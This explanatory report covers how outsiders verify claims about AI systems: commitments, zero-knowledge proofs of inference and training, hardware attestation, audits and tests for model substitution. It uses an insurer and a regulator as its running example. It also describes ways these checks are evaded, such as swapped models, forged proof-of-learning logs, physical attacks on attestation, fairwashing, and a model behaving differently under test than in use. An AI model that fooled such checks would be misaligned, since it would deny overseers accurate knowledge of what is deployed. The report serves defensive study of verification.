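# Whether verified AI processes guarantee honest and compliant outcomes

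## What does it mean to verify an AI system?

Verifying an AI system means using evidence to check whether a statement about the system or its developer is true. The statement may concern how the developer trained the system, which version customers are using, how it performed on a test, or whether it complies with a law. Developers usually keep their models and training data secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly to protect the people whose data they hold. Much of the field is therefore about how an outsider can check a statement without full access to the model or data.

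A health insurer might use a private AI model, which patients, doctors and the regulator cannot see, to decide whether to pay for treatment. The insurer tells the regulator that one named version of the model handles every case, that this version passed a fairness test, and that a member of staff reviews each refusal. Each of these is a claim, meaning a statement about an AI system or its developer that someone else wants checked. (To avoid confusion, what a patient files is called a "request" from here on.) The insurer is the prover, because it makes the claims and supplies the evidence, and the regulator who checks them is the verifier. The check produces a certificate, which may be a cryptographic proof, a signed report or an auditor's opinion. If the insurer bought its model from a developer, it is also the verifier of the developer's claims.

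The regulator ultimately wants patients to get the treatment their policies cover. A certificate applies directly only to a file, a computation, a test score or a set of documents. Most disputes about verification are over how well these show whether patients get that treatment.

### Where the idea came from

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues supplied much of the vocabulary now used to discuss AI verification. Their work grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, when AI companies were publishing non-binding ethics principles and outsiders had little means of checking whether the companies followed them. They proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence. Their model was the assurance case, a practice from nuclear and aviation engineering in which a documented argument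 links a top-level claim, such as "this plant is safe", to the evidence for it. They also surveyed the available tools, from outside audits and rewards for finding flaws to secure chips. They wrote that some important claims can't be verified, and that even with a full set of checks, governments and standards bodies would still need to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Six years later, regulators still often work from documents that the developer wrote. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Where a company does grant deeper access, it can substantially influence the assessment's timing and scope and the publication of its results. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule) graded how well public documents supported 412 of their claims about safety, evaluation and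 alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards (the short descriptions that developers publish with their models) and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. Only 38.1% of the claims had good support and 20.1% had none. Among safety claims, 26.3% had good support and 28.1% had none. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader can't tell from the document.

Cryptographic and statistical checks are meant to replace the developer's word with something more reliable. But in *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that designers of these checks rely on shared, unexamined assumptions when they turn a governance problem into a computational one, and that dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes.

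### Process and outcome

Process verification means checking that someone followed a stated procedure, such as a training run, a computation or a safety review. Outcome verification means checking that the result has the wanted property, whatever procedure produced it. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) makes the same distinction for the work of AI agents. Its outcome checker compares a submission with a hidden correct answer, while its process checker reads only the record of the steps. It says one reason people fall back on checking the process is that correct answers can be hard to obtain, because the data are proprietary or confirmation takes laboratory work. The insurer's regulator is in a similar position. Whether a refusal was right may depend on a medical judgement that doctors dispute, or on what happens to the patient a year later, but whether the named model produced the refusal has a definite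 answer today.

Process certificates are common outside AI. ISO 27001, for example, is an international standard for how a company manages information security. But a well-run company can still release a bad AI model. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, caution against applying the same approach to AI unchanged, because rules for AI must also cover how the deployed product behaves, and a model may respond differently once its inputs drift from those in use at certification.

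In mathematics, by contrast, a checker can examine the result so thoroughly that it doesn't matter how the result was found. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as too long for any human to check. Instead, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof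 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and their verdict did not depend on how Claude had arrived at it. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, describe the general arrangement as an untrusted finder paired with a small trusted checker, where a mistake by the finder can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

The Lean and Mathlib communities also had to check that Alpöge's theorem stated the Riemann Hypothesis correctly. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already had a formal version of the hypothesis that experts in number theory had vetted. The communities put that version in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that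 Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. To keep any malicious code in the original files away from the checkers, they ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

Eigner and colleagues divide every check into a claim, an artefact (the thing the tool examines) and a verdict. A good tool ensures that the verdict is right about the artefact, but it can't ensure that the artefact matches the claim. In one of their examples, a Lean formalisation has an estimate for m+5 derivatives where the author's text had m+4. Lean is correct to accept such a proof, but it proves a different statement from the one in the text.

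For the Riemann hypothesis, the gap between claim and artefact was narrow because the statement is short, public and long settled. For the insurer, no library holds a vetted definition of a fair decision on a patient's request, and fairness depends on facts about the patient that are not in the code. New requests arrive every day, so the outcome is never complete. Verifying AI systems therefore has to rely heavily on process evidence, which makes it important to know exactly what that evidence proves.

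### Honest and compliant in three senses

People use "honest" and "compliant" to mean at least three things: that the insurer's statements to the regulator are true; that the model's outputs, such as its letter explaining a refusal to a patient, are truthful; or that the insurer's conduct meets a legal rule.

Any of these can hold without the others, so each sense needs its own evidence. An insurer could accurately report that its model sometimes invents reasons in refusal letters. Another could send truthful letters but tell the regulator that staff review all refusals when no one does. A third could be candid in everything it and its model write, yet take sixty days to settle appeals when the law requires thirty. Cryptographic tools mostly address the first sense, and only for claims that can be written as a computation.

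Wasi and colleagues separate a record's integrity from its truthfulness, which are similarly easy to confuse. A digital signature guarantees that nobody has altered the reported numbers since the developer signed them, but not that the numbers came from a fair test. If the insurer tests its model only on easy requests and signs the score, the signature will still be valid. Wasi and colleagues propose that independent auditors re-run the evaluation on the same dataset, identified by a cryptographic fingerprint. That would expose an invented score, but it would expose an unrepresentative dataset only if the auditors also looked into where the examples came from or chose the examples themselves.

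### Five kinds of evidence

A commitment is a cryptographic seal on a model or a dataset. The insurer runs the model's file, together with a random number, through a mathematical function and publishes the short string that comes out. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), the string is useful because it reveals nothing about the contents and the insurer cannot later pass off different contents as the ones it sealed. If a dispute arises two years later, the regulator can be sure that it is examining the model the insurer sealed. The commitment does not show whether that model is good or whether the insurer uses it at all, and the regulator must still trust that the underlying cryptography is sound.

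A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, and no prover can do so for a false one, although Balan and colleagues note that in one large class of these proofs the second guarantee holds only if the prover's computing power is limited. Combined with a commitment, such a proof could show that a given refusal came from the sealed model without disclosing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The verifier must still trust that the claim was translated correctly into mathematical form. Some systems also need a trusted setup, in which a third party generates public data on which the security of every later proof rests. A proof that the model refused a request when given a particular medical file does not show that the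 file was accurate.

In hardware attestation, a chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Balan and colleagues mention a simpler, related use in cameras, where keys in tamper-proof chips give a viewer more confidence that a particular camera took a picture. An attestation would show the insurer which program was running on a server when it handled a request. The regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering, and must also know that the program behind the fingerprint does what people think it does. Attestation gives the regulator no information about machines that don't send one.

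Formal verification seeks to prove mathematically that a technical claim is certainly true, subject to stated assumptions. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more loosely, to include evidence that merely makes a claim likely. For example, one might try to formally prove that changing only a patient's postcode never changes the model's decision. The proof would cover every possible request, whereas a test covers only a sample. The verifier must trust the proof checker, the mathematical description of the model, and above all the specification, which states precisely what the system is supposed to do. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues judged these techniques to be in their infancy for machine learning, because real models were usually too large for them and because nobody had specified most of the properties that people cared about. Larger computers help with the first problem, but people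 would still have to specify those properties.

In a third-party audit, people from outside the company do the checking. In the version Brundage and colleagues describe for the most capable AI systems, auditors get secure access to non-public information, test the developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with relevant standards. An auditor can interview the insurer's staff and ask why refusals rose in March, which no cryptographic proof can do. But the regulator must trust the auditor's competence and independence and, in less demanding audits, much of what the company told the auditor. An accurate conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its model or the software around it.

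### Six questions between a certificate and a good outcome

Suppose the regulator now holds a valid certificate from the insurer. The certificate still leaves six questions open about the result the regulator cares about, and a strong answer to one does not make up for a weak answer to another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise argues that a treaty's verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part.

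1. Is the evidence genuine? Signatures and proofs are at their best here, since a forger would have to break the cryptography or steal a key. What stays open is whether a genuine record is also a true one, and for that someone has to look at how the insurer produced it.

2. Did the declared computation happen? Balan and colleagues describe customers who pay for one model through an online service and have no way to tell whether a cheaper one is answering. The insurer has the same temptation. A proof or an attestation for each decision would settle the matter, decision by decision. It would not settle how the developer trained the model, and when they wrote in 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no work that had linked proofs about data, training and use into one unbroken chain.

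3. Was anything left undeclared? The insurer might supply flawless proofs for 10,000 decisions and use a different system for the rest. On the international scale, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* observes that checks on public AI services would not reveal large deployments that the operator keeps private. The verifier needs a total that does not come from the prover. For the insurer that could be a count of requests from hospitals, to set against the number of proofs. For a developer's computing it is much harder to get.

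4. Does the tested property hold beyond the test? A model will not necessarily behave in the field as it did under examination, as Brundage and colleagues noted, and a dishonest operator may recognise a test and respond to it differently. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. A score on last year's requests supports a claim about requests like last year's. Beyond that the regulator needs monitoring in use, with the power to withdraw the certificate when the results diverge.

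5. Does the property express the rule? Imagine an audit set, the examples on which an auditor tests the model, of 1,000 requests, with 30 wrong decisions. The error rate is 3%, which may be under the limit. If 50 of the requests concern a rare disease and 25 of the errors fall among them, the model is wrong half the time for those patients, and a rule against unequal treatment has probably been broken by a system that passed. Choosing a fairness measure does not end the difficulty, because, as Wasi and colleagues point out, jurisdictions may adopt incompatible ones. One measure compares approval rates across whole groups; another compares them only among people who should have been approved. Shen (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, finds a gap of this kind in rules on training data, between the stated goals of transparency and the disclosures that would actually achieve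 them. The remedy is unglamorous: the insurer should publish the measure and its reasons for choosing it, and people who know the rule and the patients should be able to contest both.

6. Does following the rule produce the intended result? Say the law requires a member of staff to review every refusal, so that wrong refusals get caught. The insurer complies, and allows its reviewers one minute per file. Logs, signatures and attestations could all confirm that each review took place. To find out whether the reviews do any good, the regulator would have to look past the insurer's procedure altogether, at how many refusals independent doctors would overturn and at what became of the patients.

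## What does a proof about a model's output establish?

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. When the insurer runs its model on a patient's file to produce a refusal letter, a proof of inference shows that the letter came from the model the insurer sealed with its commitment. The insurer may need such a proof itself if, like many companies, it rents a model from a provider. It sends text to the provider's API (an interface for software) and gets text back, but nothing in the reply shows which model produced it.

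### Do providers swap models?

Some resellers probably substitute a different model for the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell indirect access to well-known commercial models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers and tested three in depth. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers also compared the statistical fingerprints of replies from 24 endpoints, each sold as a specific model, with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the comparison and another three deviated substantially.

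Zhang and colleagues report results for three grey-market sellers and are careful not to overstate them. A fall in accuracy shows that a service doesn't reproduce the original, but an unstable server could be the cause. A fingerprint that matches a different model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and it doesn't show what the seller intended.

An auditor can use a hypothesis test to check whether a provider is serving the advertised model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) does. The auditor first assumes that the provider is honest, so that its replies to any prompt follow the same probability distribution as the advertised model's. The auditor then collects replies and checks whether they are too unlikely under that assumption. A good test rarely flags an honest provider and has high power, meaning a high probability of detecting a dishonest one.

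Catching a provider that swaps only a tenth of its replies is hard, because honest providers also differ. For instance, they choose how random the wording should be and seldom publish that setting. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, first adjusts for settings that shift the whole batch of replies, then counts the individual replies that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. With 200 queries and a tenth of the replies swapped, it detected the swapping at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. In the same comparison, two earlier tests never detected the swapping once the researchers had recalibrated them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. One of the two, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*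 (2025), had beaten its rivals in that paper's own experiments.

API-TAIL almost never caught one substitute, the previous release of the same model, in tests on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. Its power there was zero when a tenth of the replies were swapped and 0.07 when a quarter were. The insurer's regulator would worry about this case, in which a company certifies a new version but keeps using the old one. The auditor also has to run the advertised model for comparison, which is easy when the weights are public, but the regulator would need a copy of the insurer's private model.

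### The steps of a proof of inference

A cryptographic proof concerns one output at a time and doesn't rely on guesses about distributions. In the usual arrangement, described in *zkComposer* (2026), the company that runs the model is the prover and the customer is the verifier.

Before it handles any requests, the insurer computes a commitment *C* to the model's weights *W* and publishes it. A patient's request *x* then arrives. The insurer runs the model, obtains an output *y*, and keeps a record of the numbers the model computed along the way. From that record it produces a proof, which it sends out together with *y*. The regulator, or the patient, runs a checking program on *C*, *x*, *y* and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the statement also includes the random seed *r* that settled those choices. The insurer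 is proving that it knows weights *W* and a secret number *s* such that

*C* = Com(*W*, *s*) and *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*).

Com is the function that makes the commitment, and *F* is the calculation the model performs. The verifier sees *C*, *x*, *r* and *y*, but not *W* or *s*.

A proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier, and sound if a dishonest one almost never can. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts a cheat's chance of success against one such system at no more than 2<sup>−103</sup> per try, if the system's hash function behaves like a random one. A cheat who made 2<sup>60</sup> tries, about a billion billion, would have less than a one in eight trillion chance of succeeding even once.

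Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if someone who had never seen the weights could have produced a transcript that looks just like the real one. Some proofs of inference, including Sable's, lack this property. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would together contain enough information to reconstruct every weight. As built, Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

The verifier can check a long calculation quickly because of a shortcut for sums. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a sum of products, *c<sub>ij</sub>* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *a<sub>ik</sub>b<sub>kj</sub>*. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, the protocol that most provers for large models use. The prover states the total of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms. In each of *n* rounds, it answers a random challenge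 with a short polynomial, and the number of terms left to sum halves. Thirty rounds reduce a sum of about a billion terms to a single value, which the prover must show is consistent with its commitments. A false total passes with probability at most *nd*/|*F*|, where *d* is the degree of the polynomials and |*F*| is the number of possible challenges. With 30 rounds, degree 2 and the 2<sup>124</sup> possible challenges in Sable, this bound is about 2<sup>−118</sup>. For steps that aren't sums, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.

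All this requires *F* to have exactly one answer for each input, and ordinary inference falls slightly short of that. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, round their results as they go, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Current full proofs therefore cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and found that the two versions had the same most likely next token (a word or part of one) at 86.3% of positions. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a similar gap for FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. None of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. An insurer that wants proofs must therefore use the whole-number model for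 its decisions, and test that model rather than the original.

The statement must also cover everything that matters. If it omits the rule for when a reply ends, a reply that stops halfway passes as complete, so Solberg builds the stopping rule into the relation. Sable derives the random seed partly from a number the customer supplies, which makes it harder for the provider to choose a convenient seed. The customer must also see the whole input, including any standing instructions the provider adds. The verifier must get the commitment from a trustworthy source other than the provider. Otherwise the provider could commit to a cheap model, give it the expensive model's name, and produce a valid proof for every reply.

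### What a proof costs

Proving is much faster than it was two years ago. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token, according to Xia and colleagues. On a single, newer GPU, Sable takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, or about 0.02 seconds per token. Attestable, a start-up, has reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its results "alpha" and for now limits the input to 16,000 tokens.

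FlashProve works at a larger scale and hides the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token. A single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, proved about 110 tokens per second. Each proof was 18.78 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in 17 seconds without a GPU. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model.

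Proving still takes far more computing time than inference. FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as to compute them. Xia and colleagues attribute this overhead partly to arithmetic that AI chips handle inefficiently and partly to the number of intermediate values a proof must account for. Whether the overhead is acceptable depends on the use. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving 10,000 insurance decisions of that length would cost $640. The insurer would need a system that hides the model's weights, which Sable does not do, but a bill near that size would be small compared with the cost of the treatments. A chat service with millions of users would find a fiftyfold overhead much harder to absorb.

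The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* described even commercial proof systems as early-stage infrastructure that could not simply replace ordinary model serving. FlashProve has since shown that a proof can cover a very large model, but neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*.

A buyer would also need to check what each proof covers. In FlashProve's main benchmark, a proof covered one token per request. Ticong reports that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to speed, so a buyer has little reason to accept less. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check random sampling. The software needs scrutiny too, because although Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, the team does not promise that the paper,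 the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. The fast verifier and a slower one written in Lean did agree on every test proof.

### Three cheaper checks

Developers can give up some of the guarantee, or ask the verifier to trust more people, in return for a lower price.

| Method | What a pass shows | Cost | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The output is exactly what the committed model gives for this input | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, for FlashProve | The cryptography, the checking software and the source of the commitment |
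| Sampled checks | The output probably did not come from a model that behaves very differently | Milliseconds of proving | The cryptography, and experiments suggesting that a different model leaves detectable traces |
| Exact re-execution | The declared model and set-up reproduce the output to the last bit | Almost nothing for the prover, one repeat run for the verifier | Whoever holds the weights and repeats the run |
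| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip signed for a particular program | About 1% of throughput, in a simulation | The chip's maker, the chip's physical security and whoever reviewed the program |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a small random part of the calculation. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit computes its value from units in the layer before. The prover commits to all these values. The verifier picks a random unit in the output layer, looks up the values that feed into it, and recalculates it using the weights of the declared model. It then repeats this check on one of those earlier units, and continues back until it reaches the input. Checking isolated units worked badly, because two models' values tended to diverge only in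 the later layers. A full path always ends at the input, which the prover cannot change.

The method cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model, the check caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the declared model. Anchuri and colleagues call this guarantee "other-model soundness". It is weaker than ordinary soundness because a prover might start from the right model and then tamper with the calculation. They tried several natural forms of tampering and caught them all, but these experiments don't rule out a more effective method. The basic protocol also reveals some information about the model.

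Sampling works best when the same party faces many checks. If each check had a 1% chance of exposing an insurer that always used the wrong model, 500 independent checks would expose it with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99.3%. A regulator could rely on that, particularly if it could impose a heavy fine, but a patient who wanted to know about one refusal could not.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies spot checks to ordinary inference, including its rounding, with proofs designed to hide the weights. The provider doesn't have to switch to a whole-number model, but the verifier has to accept small numerical differences and a threshold for larger ones. At the default setting, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the computational work or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Lowering that share to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and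 multiplies the work of proving by 6.6. Song chose the default to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and it should do that well. It suits the insurer less, since a long letter that agrees to pay may differ by only one word from one that refuses.

A verifier with access to the weights can run the model again and compare the outputs. Two honest runs can differ slightly because of rounding, which could let a dishonest prover pass off a real change as noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences mostly come from how the model is run. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of GPU, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Most of these settings stay fixed during operation, so the prover only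 has to log one extra whole number, the batch size, each time the model runs. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces several Nvidia GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor, so the verifier doesn't need identical hardware. Repeated runs did not always match for some compressed models, whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, but providers can avoid that software.

Re-execution gives a yes-or-no answer and requires almost no work from the prover. But someone outside the company has to hold the model and, in the insurer's case, the patients' medical files. The regulator could appoint a trusted laboratory to re-run a random sample of decisions, but everyone else would have to rely on the laboratory's report.

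### Attestation and physical access

Hardware attestation adds the least overhead for a busy service. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes a design that uses the security features of Nvidia's H100 and reached 99% of normal throughput in simulations. Anthropic has sketched a similar service that would decrypt customers' data only when processing it, though it describes the work as early. Attestation works only on suitable hardware, and Song notes that attestation tied to particular GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

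In 2025, as SecurityWeek reported, researchers found that someone with physical access to a server could undermine the attestations of recent Intel and AMD processors and, through them, those of Nvidia GPUs. Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope for its products. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same view and said it had no plans for mitigations, and that there was no evidence anyone had used the technique in practice. An article carried by Wombatech (2025) quotes a security specialist who was surprised by the companies' position because he thought the whole point of the technology was to protect against people with physical access.

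His objection is especially strong for AI verification. A company that rents secure servers mainly wants protection from outsiders, which the data centre's locks and guards help provide. When a regulator asks the insurer for an attestation, the insurer is the party under suspicion and may own the building. The regulator could require the machines to be kept in a facility that the insurer cannot enter unsupervised. There are also software countermeasures, but the researchers expect them to be expensive. Meta told the journalist that WhatsApp has extra protections that would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attacker could still extract secrets from the chip. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* adds occasional zero-knowledge proofs at random, so that a forged attestation might be discovered.

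### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the insurer uses the strongest method and attaches a full zero-knowledge proof to every decision. The proof is still valid if an employee left three pages out of the patient's file. The hospital could prevent this by signing the complete file before sending it, provided the statement being proved also requires the signature to match. The patient should also check that the letter they receive matches the output *y*, because someone may have edited it after the model finished.

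A larger gap is that the equation *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*) has no term for what the patient's policy covers or whether the treatment is necessary. An insurer could commit to a model that refuses every expensive treatment, or one that cites policy clauses that don't exist. Each wrongful refusal would satisfy the equation, so completeness would guarantee that the insurer could produce a valid proof of it. Soundness wouldn't protect the patient, because the insurer's claim about the computation would be true. The equation also doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, which would need a separate proof.

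Ticong therefore advises businesses to evaluate accuracy and safety separately, even when the model's identity is certain. A proof of inference makes this evaluation more useful. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one on its customers. If the auditor tests the model behind the published commitment, and each refusal carries a proof against that same commitment, the insurer cannot use a more lenient model for inspections. The auditor still has to test whether the committed model treats patients fairly, using requests for which independent doctors have determined the right answer.

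## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

The commitment in a proof of inference fixes a model's weights, but it doesn't show how the developer produced them. Suppose the developer that sold the insurer its model says it trained the model only on requests that doctors had decided, after removing every patient's postcode. The insurer can't check either claim by looking at the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a cryptographic fingerprint of a finished model doesn't show whether the model came from the procedure its developer describes. An engineer can usually work out what ordinary software will do by reading it, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that mean little to someone reading them.

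A proof of training would tie those numbers to a dataset and a procedure. *ZKBoost* (2026) gives a compact definition for models built from decision trees, which are much simpler than language models. The developer publishes commitments to a dataset *D* and a model *M*. It then proves in zero knowledge that it knows a dataset and a model that match the commitments and satisfy *M* = Train(*D*). Training a neural network also requires a set of initial weights *W*<sub>0</sub> and a random seed *r*, so after *T* steps the statement becomes

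*W<sub>T</sub>* = Train(*W*<sub>0</sub>, *D*, *r*).

### Why training is harder to prove than inference

In each step of training, the computer runs the model on a small batch of examples and measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands or millions of times, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced.

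Proving even one training step is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds to prove one step for an image classifier with about 10 million weights. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with some extra training, is easier to prove because the developer can leave most of the weights unchanged and train a small add-on. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one such step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would occupy one GPU for two to four weeks.

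Rounding differences cause more trouble in training than in inference. In inference, a small difference affects only one reply, but in training it changes the weights that the next step starts from. Two runs with the same data and settings can therefore diverge even when the developer is honest.

The verifier also has no correct answer to compare the final weights with, so it has to check the training steps that produced them. Inference has one right output for a given set of weights, input and random seed, but training can end in many different sets of weights that work about equally well, and nobody knows in advance which of them an honest run will reach.

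### Proof-of-learning and its failure

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to do this without heavy cryptography. The developer trains as usual but keeps a log of the weights at regular intervals, the examples in each batch, signatures of the data and the training settings. A verifier loads one set of saved weights *W<sub>t</sub>*, repeats the next *k* steps and obtains *W*′<sub>*t*+*k*</sub>. The segment passes if the result is close enough to the weights in the log:

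*d*(*W*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub>, *W*′<sub>*t*+*k*</sub>) < *δ*.

Here *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights. The verifier sets the tolerance *δ* above the differences that rounding normally causes, but far below the distance between two separately trained models. To save computation, the verifier repeats only the largest updates, assuming that a forged log would contain suspiciously large jumps.

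Jia and colleagues wanted to let the owner of a stolen model show that it had done the training, and to let a company that paid others to train a model check their work. They argued that forging a log for an existing model would take at least as much computing as training it, because the training procedure is so hard to run backwards. They supported this with analysis and experiments, but did not prove that every forgery would take that much computing.

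Another team soon published forgeries that took less computation. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia et al., 2022), the seven inventors of proof-of-learning and Congyu Fang found that the published forgeries either couldn't be reproduced or worked only when the verifier chose lax settings. But the group also produced forgeries that passed under many settings and took a fraction of the computation earlier ones needed.

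Fang and colleagues traced the weakness partly to the tolerance. Nobody has a precise enough model of how rounding noise affects training to set a threshold that provably accepts honest logs and rejects forged ones. A dishonest prover could also influence the choice of which updates to repeat. In addition, the security argument relied on the assumption that someone who already has the final weights can't find a valid path to them that takes less computation than training. Whether this is true is an open problem in learning theory. Fang and colleagues had no practical attack that exploited this assumption, but they concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

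### Replaying training exactly

Later designs try to remove the tolerance or fix more of the run in advance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) controls the rounding differences between machines so that an auditor can replay the training. In one comparison, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5, so the auditor did at least as much work as the developer. The auditor must also be a trusted third party, because the method doesn't hide the data. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer seals the initial model, the dataset and the training rules before training starts. The checkers can then work out for themselves which examples belong in each batch.

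*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a working system that replays only about 1% of the updates. Software on the developer's machine takes small fingerprints of the weights before and after every update, along with a fingerprint of the batch, and adds them to a signed log. Each entry depends on the one before, forming a chain that breaks if anyone later changes an entry. After the fingerprints are in the log, a pseudorandom number determines whether the software must replay that update. A developer who aborts a run to avoid a replay fails the check.

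For a language model with 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Liu and Sharma also secretly added, removed and swapped training data in their experiments. The system almost always detected changes that earlier research had found large enough to corrupt a model. An older statistical method often missed added data.

The low price depends on assuming that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate the program that signs the log, even though it runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make this difficult, and describe a slower version that would use cryptographic proofs instead. The disguise may be adequate for their main purpose, a public leaderboard on which researchers show that they didn't train on the test questions. A regulator dealing with a company that has billions of dollars at stake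 would have less reason to rely on it.

### A design for the largest models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for verifying pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The design is meant for rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations but relies on developers to report the number. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim to reduce the developer's extra cost to a few percent by proving random samples of the training run instead of all of it.

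Before training, the developer writes a complete plan covering the model's architecture, the order of the data, the random seeds and the rounding rules. It then publishes

*h* = *H*(*H*(plan) ‖ *R*(data) ‖ *R*(*W*<sub>0</sub>)),

where *H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and ‖ means placing one string after another. *R* is the root of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the developer hashes each piece of the data, then hashes the hashes together in groups until only one is left. It can later reveal a single training example and prove with a few extra hashes that the example was in the sealed dataset, without revealing the rest. The auditor then picks some examples at random, and the developer must prove that it carried out a first training step on them according to the plan.

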